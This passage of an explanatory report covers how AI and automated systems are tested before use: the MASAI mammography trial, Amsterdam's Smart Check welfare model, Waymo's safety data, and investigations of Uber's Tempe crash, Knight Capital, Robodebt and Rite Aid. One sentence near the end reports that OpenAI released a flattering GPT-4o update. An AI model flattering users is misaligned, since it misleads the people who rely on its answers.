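| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI, screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. For the main test, the researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI narrowly passed, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

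The rates imply about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI (82 rather than 93), while screening with AI found 76 more cancers. On these figures, most of the additional cancers would not have appeared as interval cancers. Some would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused illness, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. It is somewhat reassuring that the additional invasive cancers were mainly small ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that the lowest-grade early growths did not increase. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

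The MASAI result also applies to only one version of the software, version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%. Version 2.1 seems better, but a hospital that installs it would send different women to a second radiologist than the trial did. Running a new trial of 100,000 women for every update would be impractical, so a hospital could compare both versions on old mammograms, run the new one on current patients without acting on its results, and keep counting interval cancers after the switch.

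### Language models in care

There is less trial evidence for open-ended diagnosis. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. They scored 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The doctors evidently gained little from the model, although it scored 92% on its own. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the trial did not involve treating patients.

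A trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, published in late 2025, took place in real consultations but gave the model a less dangerous task, which was to listen to the consultation and draft the medical note. Researchers randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two such AI scribes or to neither for two months. Doctors given Nabla cut the time they spent on notes by 9.5% compared with those who had no scribe, while Microsoft's product made no clear difference. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which a laboratory test of the drafts could not have predicted. They also reported occasional errors that mattered clinically. The trial was designed to measure doctors' time, so it is not good evidence on whether patients were better or worse off.

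### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate, through several of these stages. A caseworker normally makes this choice. Investigators can then ask for bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes, and in more than half of cases they find nothing wrong. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing the model in 2019 and hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

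#### Assessment and consultation

The city took many of the precautions that experts recommend. It carried out data protection and human rights assessments, and chose a type of model whose scores staff could trace to particular facts about an applicant. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and past benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved.

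The city dropped age and several other variables in response to comments from the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and advocates. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. It considered using an algorithm on all applicants disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

#### A trial without consequences

The city had trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It then ran what was in effect a silent trial, applying the model to applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and having investigators re-examine those the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often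 than women. The city found the opposite pattern among its caseworkers, who wrongly investigated Dutch nationals and women more often.

Whether a model like this counts as biased depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists who audited Smart Check with the city's help, give these figures for the original version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
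|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth suggests bias against Dutch ones. A model generally can't equalise all four between two groups that differ in how many applications really need investigation. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

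To correct the bias, the data scientists gave past cases that deserved investigation less weight in training if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more weight if the applicant had a Western one. They did the reverse for cases that did not deserve investigation. The gap on the chosen measure almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the share of wrong flags grew, and so did the disadvantage for full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

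#### The live pilot

In 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 new applications over about three months, this time with real consequences. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were no more likely to be right. The bias had also changed direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22% more often than men.

A badly chosen threshold could explain the extra flags. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of recipients, so a cutoff that suited the training cases was too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. The pilot was small, so chance may have contributed. If equal numbers of women and men had applied, and the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, a gap at least that large would arise by chance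 about one time in five. The city could have avoided some of this uncertainty by calculating, before the pilot, how many applications it needed to detect a bias of a given size.

Accounts differ on whether a caseworker also screened each application. The Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, which left the city without a direct comparison. The alderman for social affairs stopped the project in November 2023. It had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

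The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official Dutch entry for Smart Check, lists the model as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes equal treatment and better judgement than staff among the model's advantages, despite the pilot's results.

#### Two readings of the case

Some of those involved think the testing worked. The city found the faults after 1,600 applications instead of tens of thousands, and stopped. The project's manager wanted another 12 months to fix the model. One of the project's data scientists noted that cancelling it meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found biased.

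Critics think the project should never have begun. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned before the pilot that correcting one bias could leave others, such as bias against migrant women in particular postcodes. De Zwart objected more fundamentally to judging people by what others had done in the past, and suggested that the city look for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, finds it hard to say whether governments should use such algorithms at all, but notes that discrimination can really be established only after it has occurred.

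On the model itself, the pilot supports the first reading, since the desk assessments and the bias correction had all pointed towards approval. But no pilot could have resolved the Participation Council's objection, which would have applied to an accurate model too. It raised a political question that elected councillors should have decided before the city spent most of the money. They learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

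### Driverless cars

Companies usually release driverless cars in stages. At first, a safety driver sits at the wheel, ready to take over. The company then removes the driver, often carrying only its own employees as passengers, before it opens the service to the public in a limited area. Later it adds districts, airports and motorways. Safety drivers do not prevent every crash, as the fatal Uber crash described in the section on investigations shows.

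#### The crash record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. In their first million miles without a human driver, its cars had two collisions serious enough to report to the police, according to Waymo (2023). By June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million such miles in five metropolitan areas.

Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published totals and percentages. The 95% intervals use the standard formula for counts and assume the human rate is known exactly, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

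| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. Waymo has driven nearly as far as the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but the calculation required that there be no deaths over that distance. People have died in crashes involving Waymo cars, including one in which another car ran into a stopped Waymo. The evidence is much stronger for serious injuries than for deaths.

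The human benchmark uses police records from the same cities, leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. For crashes with any injury, Waymo also raised the human figure, assuming that 32% of them go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo did not correct the other two benchmarks, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

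Results for a single city can be much weaker evidence than they look. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in the Atlanta area, where it has driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about two such crashes over that distance, and about 15% of the time they would have none by chance.

Waymo wrote this comparison itself. Outsiders can check the crashes, because US rules require companies to report them to the government, but the mileage figures come from Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that researchers can therefore study crash rates only for operators that publish their mileage, so Waymo's results are not evidence about its competitors.

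Other sources report similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, studied about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Austin was an exception, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026), although Waymo's own injury figures there are among its better ones. Insurance claims allow a comparison with newer cars, which are safer than the average car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models, and 92% fewer than drivers overall.

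#### Defects that appeared in service

A vehicle with a low crash rate can still have a serious defect. In late 2025, the school district in Austin reported about 20 cases in which Waymo cars had driven past a stopped school bus, which is illegal because children may be crossing the road. No car hit a child, so these cases would not appear in a table of crashes. Some of them happened after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem, and the company issued a recall in December.

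The same month, a power cut in San Francisco switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation first. So many cars asked at once that the replies came late, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Testing cars one at a time would not have revealed this problem. A stopping rule for a driverless fleet should therefore cover traffic violations and blocked roads as well as injuries.

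#### Approval of driverless vehicles

Countries that follow United Nations vehicle regulations require an authority to approve each type of vehicle before it is sold. The first UN regulation on automated driving covered only lane keeping, originally at up to 60 km/h and later at up to 130 km/h. In January 2026, a UN working party finished a draft regulation on automated driving in general, which its parent body was due to vote on that June. The draft would require an audit of the manufacturer, tests on tracks and roads, reports on vehicles in service, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

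The US federal government does not approve vehicles before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator can investigate defects and require recalls after sale. A vehicle without a steering wheel may need an exemption from some standards. States decide who may operate on their roads. California, for example, issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial service.

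Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than Waymo's benchmark, which includes crashes by drunk and reckless drivers. The government planned to allow trials of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 and to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

### Consent and reversibility

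Passengers agree to ride in a driverless taxi when they order one, but a trial on public roads also exposes pedestrians and others who cannot each be asked for consent. A regulator or elected council therefore has to decide for everyone exposed. In medicine, an ethics committee normally reviews a trial, and patients can usually refuse to take part. Welfare applicants could refuse in theory, but those who need the money may not feel free to. Many would probably want to refuse. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that benefit recipients reject AI in welfare decisions and that a right of appeal increases their trust only slightly.

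Where consent is weak, it matters more that the organisation can undo a mistake. A bank can approve a loan that its model wrongly refused, if it notices within a few days. A welfare office can withdraw a flag but can't undo a home visit, and nobody can undo a crash. The harder a mistake is to reverse, the more evidence an organisation needs from silent trials and tests before the system's output affects anyone.

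Article 60 of the EU's AI Act applies both principles to tests of stand-alone high-risk systems in real-world conditions. In the text adopted in 2024, the provider must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority and obtain its approval. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the provider may go ahead, unless national law rules out tacit approval. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to another six. Qualified people must oversee it, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. The people tested must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without a penalty. Police tests don't need consent if asking for it would prevent the test, but the test must not harm the people involved. By contrast, the US government's rules exempt certified small pilots from the minimum practices for high-impact AI.

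Under Article 60, a welfare office that wanted to repeat Amsterdam's pilot as a six-month test could include only applicants who agreed. Applicants with something to hide would be more likely to refuse, so the office would learn less about how well the model finds errors. Once the office puts a system into permanent use under the Act's full duties, it has to inform applicants, but they can no longer refuse.

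## Investigations of systems that failed

Amsterdam found the faults in its welfare model during a pilot and ended the project. In the five cases below, an organisation put a system with a serious fault into use, and officials later worked out why it hadn't been stopped beforehand. Investigators can demand logs, emails and testimony that outside researchers rarely see, so their reports describe in unusual detail which checks the organisation did and which it skipped.

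Two of the systems, Knight Capital's order router and Australia's Robodebt scheme, followed rules that people had written and used no machine learning. Their lessons about approving, updating and supervising software apply equally to learned models. Their lessons about finding faults apply less well, because a programmer or lawyer can read a written rule and see that it is wrong, while testers usually have to run a learned model on many cases to find its faults.

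### Uber's test car in Tempe

In early 2018, Uber was testing self-driving software in modified Volvo cars on public roads in Tempe, Arizona. One employee sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the tests after one of the cars killed a pedestrian. It published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

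Uber's cars had driven this route, an 11-mile loop, about 50,000 times. If every trip was a full loop, they covered some 560,000 miles. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would cause about 0.006 deaths over that distance, so the record provided almost no evidence about fatal crashes. Uber also trained its operators for three weeks, partly on a closed course where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians, including some who crossed the road away from a marked crossing.

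The designers of Uber's driving software had not allowed for people who cross in the middle of a block. Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could no longer tell which way the object was moving. When it detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second because Uber worried about false alarms and sudden stops. If, after that second, braking as hard as its limits allowed could no longer prevent the crash, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager without experience in safety management.

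Two other safeguards were missing. The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off in self-driving mode because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In autumn 2017, Uber had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Cruise, a competitor, used two, according to Fortune (2019).

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane stretch of road with no crossing. The car's log recorded what the software did.

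| Seconds before impact | Action of the software |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects an object and classifies it as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies it as unknown and treats it as standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown several times |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies it as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies it as unknown, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies it as a bicycle in the car's path, registers an emergency and holds back the brakes |
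| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and begins a gradual slowdown |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone, had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up a second before the impact.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's drug impairment and Arizona's weak oversight of such tests. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. But the investigators reviewed research on people who monitor automated systems for failures and concluded that "humans are very poor at this task". People watch a system less closely as its failures become rarer. Uber had evidence of this problem among its own staff. In the year before the crash, it caught 18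 operators breaking its phone rule and dismissed nine of them. Yet supervisors rarely checked the video recordings of operators.

Several prerequisites could have exposed the fault. An STPA analyst would have asked when failing to brake is unsafe, and the one-second delay is an obvious answer. By a rough calculation, if the car had braked as hard as its software allowed as soon as it registered the emergency, it would have slowed to about 20 mph at impact, a speed most pedestrians survive. Uber could also have tested the car on a closed course by moving one of its dummies across the road with a bicycle. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the car's original emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse, but a British test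 centre got similar results with a real car and a dummy.

After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars so that both braking systems could run at the same time. The conflict was therefore solvable, but Uber had chosen to test on public roads before solving it. No authority had asked to see a safety plan. The federal road safety regulator invited developers to submit a safety assessment, but by late 2019 only 16 had done so, although 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB recommended that the regulator make the assessments compulsory and evaluate them.

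### Knight Capital's order router

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure to a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete. They didn't retest the function, which from then on would have sent orders endlessly if anyone had switched it on.

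Knight did assess its controls, because a new rule required brokers to manage the risks of automated trading from July 2011. The compliance department listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but the reviewers did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. That October, a trading desk accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without considering whether other systems could also send wrong orders. The annual certificate that the chief executive signed in March 2012 stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the firm's controls complied.

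In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last. Knight did not require a second person to check the work. It installed the code on a few servers at a time over several days, but this did not reveal the mistake, probably because no orders used the setting until the programme opened on 1 August.

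That morning, before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. When trading began, the eighth server received customers' orders with the reused setting and started sending orders without stopping. Staff tried to fix this by removing the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half the volume, so other investors paid or received distorted prices.

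The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule on automated trading. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

The missing precautions would have taken little work. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the loss, that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter, and that proper monitoring of the emails could also have prevented the events. An analyst using FMEA looks for failures such as one server keeping the old code. An automatic limit on orders would have contained the loss even if every other check had failed.

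The lesson for machine learning is mainly about updates. A hospital that runs eight copies of a sepsis model can also fail to update one of them. The error may be harder to notice, because the outdated copy would produce plausible scores rather than 4 million trades.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australian welfare recipients had to report their earnings every two weeks, and higher earnings reduced their payments. The Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, automatically compared these reports with annual income records from the tax office. It divided a person's yearly income equally among the 26 fortnights and treated any excess over the reported amount as a sign of unreported earnings. People who couldn't prove otherwise received a demand for repayment.

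Averaging annual income gives the wrong fortnightly figures for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The yearly total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If, in a simplified version of the rules, benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200, the calculation gives an overpayment of A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and the person receives a demand for A$5,200 that they do not owe.

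The government had one prerequisite in place, a legal review, which found the fault. In November 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Staff at the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme, also had doubts, and in 2014 an assistant director objected that the proposal was going forward without testing with stakeholders (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). But the proposal that went to ministers for approval in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle to it.

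The scheme began as a pilot and then expanded. A test on old cases would have quickly shown how inaccurate averaging was. Social policy professor Peter Whiteford analysed government data and found that almost no recipient with income had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter. Similar evidence existed before launch. In 2014, about 53% of casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next, according to The Conversation.

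Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, and recovered more than A$750 million, according to SBS. Mothers of people who died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the inquiry, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government reached a A$1.8 billion settlement in 2020 and offered another A$475 million in September 2025, according to iTnews.

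Warnings continued after launch. Tribunals rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the scheme continued. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, investigated in 2017 and concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The government abandoned averaging only after its own chief legal adviser found it unlawful in September 2019.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the commissioner's preface described dishonesty and collusion to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues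 while they prepared the proposal for ministers, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The NACC cleared the other four. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution because their key admissions were not admissible in a criminal court.

The lawyers had already given the right answer, but their advice needed to reach the people who made the decision. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended attaching any such legal advice to the proposal that ministers receive, with a statement on whether the government's central legal office agrees with it. Ministers who knew of the legal obstacle could still have changed the law, which would have made averaging lawful but no more accurate, so they would also have needed the results of an accuracy test.

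### Rite Aid's face recognition

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used face recognition in some of its shops to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. Cameras photographed everyone who came in, and software compared each face with a database of at least tens of thousands of images. When it found a match, employees received an alert on their phones, usually with an instruction to approach the person and ask them to leave. Face recognition is a learned system, unlike Knight's router and Robodebt.

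The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, said in a court complaint that Rite Aid ran a pilot of the programme without testing its accuracy before or during the pilot (FTC, 2023). An internal presentation recommending expansion after the pilot listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". The contract with the first supplier expressly disclaimed the product's accuracy, which ought to have prompted a test. According to the FTC's summary of the case, Rite Aid knew about the false matches by the time it hired a second supplier, but again asked for no test results.

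Rite Aid's face recognition system produced thousands of false matches. In five days, one person's image triggered more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops across the country. Employees followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of their families and called the police. In one case, staff called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her with an image that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in areas where they were not. Alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were also more likely to have low confidence scores, which employees generally couldn't see.

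Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rite Aid Banned From AI Facial Recognition by FTC After Misuse* (2023). Because of the settlement, no court tested the complaint's allegations.

Rite Aid could have seen the danger with simple arithmetic before installing any cameras. If a shop has 1,000 customers a day, a database of 20,000 images, and software that wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, it will make 20 million comparisons and get about 20 false alerts a day. If one listed person comes in each day and the software always recognises them, about 5% of alerts are correct. Rite Aid told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and each addition raised the number of false alerts. It also used blurry images, which would have made the error rate per comparison higher than in a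 supplier's test on good photographs.

Rite Aid could have measured the rate of false alerts by running the software for a month without sending alerts to store staff, while trained reviewers compared the two photographs behind each alert. Reviewers would have needed to record the results by race and sex, because the average rate could have been acceptable even if the rate for Black women was much higher.

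### A lender's model in Massachusetts

In July 2025, the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company, after investigating the company's underwriting models. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had trained the models on staff members' discretionary decisions and had not tested whether they treated racial groups differently.

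One of the inputs was the average default rate of the college an applicant had attended. Such an input can lead a model to refuse one racial group more often even when race is not an input. Suppose a model refuses 50% of applicants from colleges with high default rates and 20% of everyone else. If 60% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants went to such colleges, it refuses 38% of Black applicants and 26% of white applicants. According to the attorney general, Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to be refused or to get worse terms. A separate rule automatically turned down applicants who did not have at least a green card, the US permit for permanent residents.

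The settlement requires Earnest to test its models for such effects, which it had allegedly failed to do before. The test is a simple comparison of refusal rates and loan terms between racial groups, but lenders in the United States generally may not ask applicants for their race, so they have to estimate it from surnames and addresses. If they find a gap, they can check whether a model without the college's default rate predicts repayment equally well. Like Rite Aid, Earnest settled before any trial.

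### Which hazards were known

The cases differ in how much the organisation knew before the harm occurred.

| Case | Who knew of the hazard | Check most likely to have exposed or stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Trainers and operators knew that people cross anywhere; the software's design ignored it | Staged crossing on a closed course |
| Knight Capital | Nobody knew that the eighth server had the old code, though 97 emails pointed to a fault | Second person checks the installation |
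| Robodebt | Government lawyers had advised that averaging was unlawful | Legal advice and accuracy results go to ministers |
| Rite Aid | Staff learned of false matches early in use | Count of false matches during the pilot |
| Earnest | Allegedly nobody, because the company did not look | Comparison of refusal rates by group |

The fault at Knight was the only one that was truly unknown, and even there employees had received emails containing the information. At Rite Aid and Earnest, a basic test would have given the companies evidence they lacked. At Uber, the staff who trained the operators planned for jaywalkers, but the engineers built software that didn't account for them, and there was no safety team to compare the two.

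Robodebt is the clearest example of a hazard that officials knew about and ignored, and they could have ignored another test report just as they ignored the legal advice. An organisation in this position needs someone who receives warnings directly, has no stake in the launch, and can stop it. OpenAI had a milder form of the same problem when it released the flattering GPT-4o update despite expert testers' unease. Even an independent reviewer can fail, as the Ombudsman did when it reached the wrong conclusion after a senior official intentionally misled its investigation.

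### What a case report can prove

An investigation is good at establishing how a particular failure happened. The evidence in Knight's case is nearly conclusive, because Power Peg could not have run on the eighth server if the technician had removed it. The evidence in Uber's case is somewhat weaker, because the claim that the Volvo's brakes would have prevented the death rests on simulations and a re-enactment. With Robodebt, nobody can be sure what ministers would have done with the legal advice.

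Investigations of failed systems can't establish how much a safeguard reduces failures in general. Suppose investigators study five failed systems and find that none had an independent safety review. If 80% of all organisations skip these reviews and the reviews make no difference, there is still about a one-in-three chance that all five would lack one (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so the finding would not be strong evidence that reviews work. To learn whether they do, researchers would also need to know how common reviews are among organisations whose systems did not fail, but investigators don't examine those organisations' internal records.

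Officials also investigate an unusual selection of failures. Uber's crash killed someone on a public road, and the whole market could see Knight's loss within minutes. Robodebt affected hundreds of thousands of people, yet the Royal Commission came only after a change of government in 2022. A hiring filter that wrongly rejects a few applicants a week may never be investigated. There are no reports on accidents that an assessment prevented, so a collection of investigations will contain many examples of missing checks and hardly any of checks that worked.

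Hindsight makes the missed warnings look more obvious than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who are told how an event turned out judge that outcome to have been more likely than people who are not told do. Knight's 97 emails were not designed as alerts, and staff generally did not read messages of that type. Judging how careless this was would require knowing how many similar messages arrived on days when nothing went wrong. Hindsight is a much weaker objection to criticism of Robodebt, where the lawyers gave their advice months before approval, and of Uber, which was already training its operators to watch for jaywalkers.

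A report's purpose affects how far readers can rely on it. The NTSB investigates to prevent accidents and does not assign legal blame, which makes companies more willing to cooperate. Uber gave it detailed data and reran the crash with newer software. The accounts of Knight, Rite Aid and Earnest come from authorities that were building a case and had reason to emphasise what the companies did wrong. The companies also had reason to settle rather than dispute each fact.

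Reports on near misses would correct some of this bias. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system in which US pilots and controllers describe errors that did not lead to an accident. For AI, such reports could include cases where a second technician found the missing server or a silent trial exposed the false matches. They would not give reliable rates, because people choose what to report, but they would show some of the checks that worked. Organisations also have to use them well. Knight had a warning ten months before its collapse, when it lost $7.5 million, but it corrected only the fault that had caused that loss.

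## Whether organisations carry out the required assessments

In several of the cases above, an organisation skipped a check that would have taken little effort. A rule that requires such checks helps only if organisations follow it. The best public record of whether they do comes from the US government, because federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Under memorandum M-25-21, the inventory should also show which uses an agency considers high-impact and how far it has got with the required safeguards.

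### Three ways around the US requirements

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to either adopt the memorandum's seven minimum practices for every high-impact AI use or stop that use. An agency can avoid some or all of these practices by finding that the AI is not "a principal basis" for a decision, by calling the use a pilot, or by granting itself a waiver.

The memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact, such as identifying people by their faces or deciding whom to hire, but officials can exempt a use by concluding that the AI is not a principal basis for the decision. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* criticised how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied a similar test in the Biden administration's rules. The article argues that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor, not the main one. DHS instead tended to exempt a tool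 if a human reviewed its output. For example, it exempted a system that distinguishes people from animals and vehicles at the border because an agent looks at the output before acting, even though the system is meant to help agents find and detain people.

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, adopted a more careful version of this position. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM told agencies that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, because the review supplies its own justification. On this view, most AI that helps evaluate applicants for federal jobs needs neither a test nor an impact assessment. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology,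 a nonprofit, objected that a tool's summaries and recommendations could still strongly influence who gets the job.

OPM's argument is weakest for the people an official never considers. Suppose software ranks 500 applicants and an official carefully reads only the top 20 applications. The official has an independent reason for each of those 20 decisions, but the ranking is the only reason the other 480 applicants were rejected.

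To exempt a small, certified pilot, an agency must also let people opt out where possible, and it should still apply the minimum practices where practicable, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. The agency's chief AI officer must certify each waiver annually.

Agencies have rarely used waivers. The Department of Energy issued one of the few, excusing a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from an independent review, although it did not class the tool as high-impact. Agencies prefer instead to find that the AI is not a principal basis for a decision, probably because that finding removes all seven required practices at once.

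### How much of their AI agencies call high-impact

The share of high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories varied enormously, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*

| Department | High-impact share of its AI uses |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 59% |
| Justice | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 23% |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | Under 1% (two of nearly 450) |

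Some of this variation arises because the agencies do different work. NASA listed only one of its 425 uses as high-impact, which is unsurprising for an agency that makes few decisions about individual members of the public. The HHS figure is harder to explain because the memorandum presumes that many medical uses are high-impact.

How often a department overrode the presumption is more informative. HHS did so for 13 uses and kept two as high-impact. DHS did so for 46 active uses and listed 51 as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. These counts omit uses that a department never presumed to be high-impact, such as a tool HHS plans to use to do the first scoring of essays from health care scholarship applicants.

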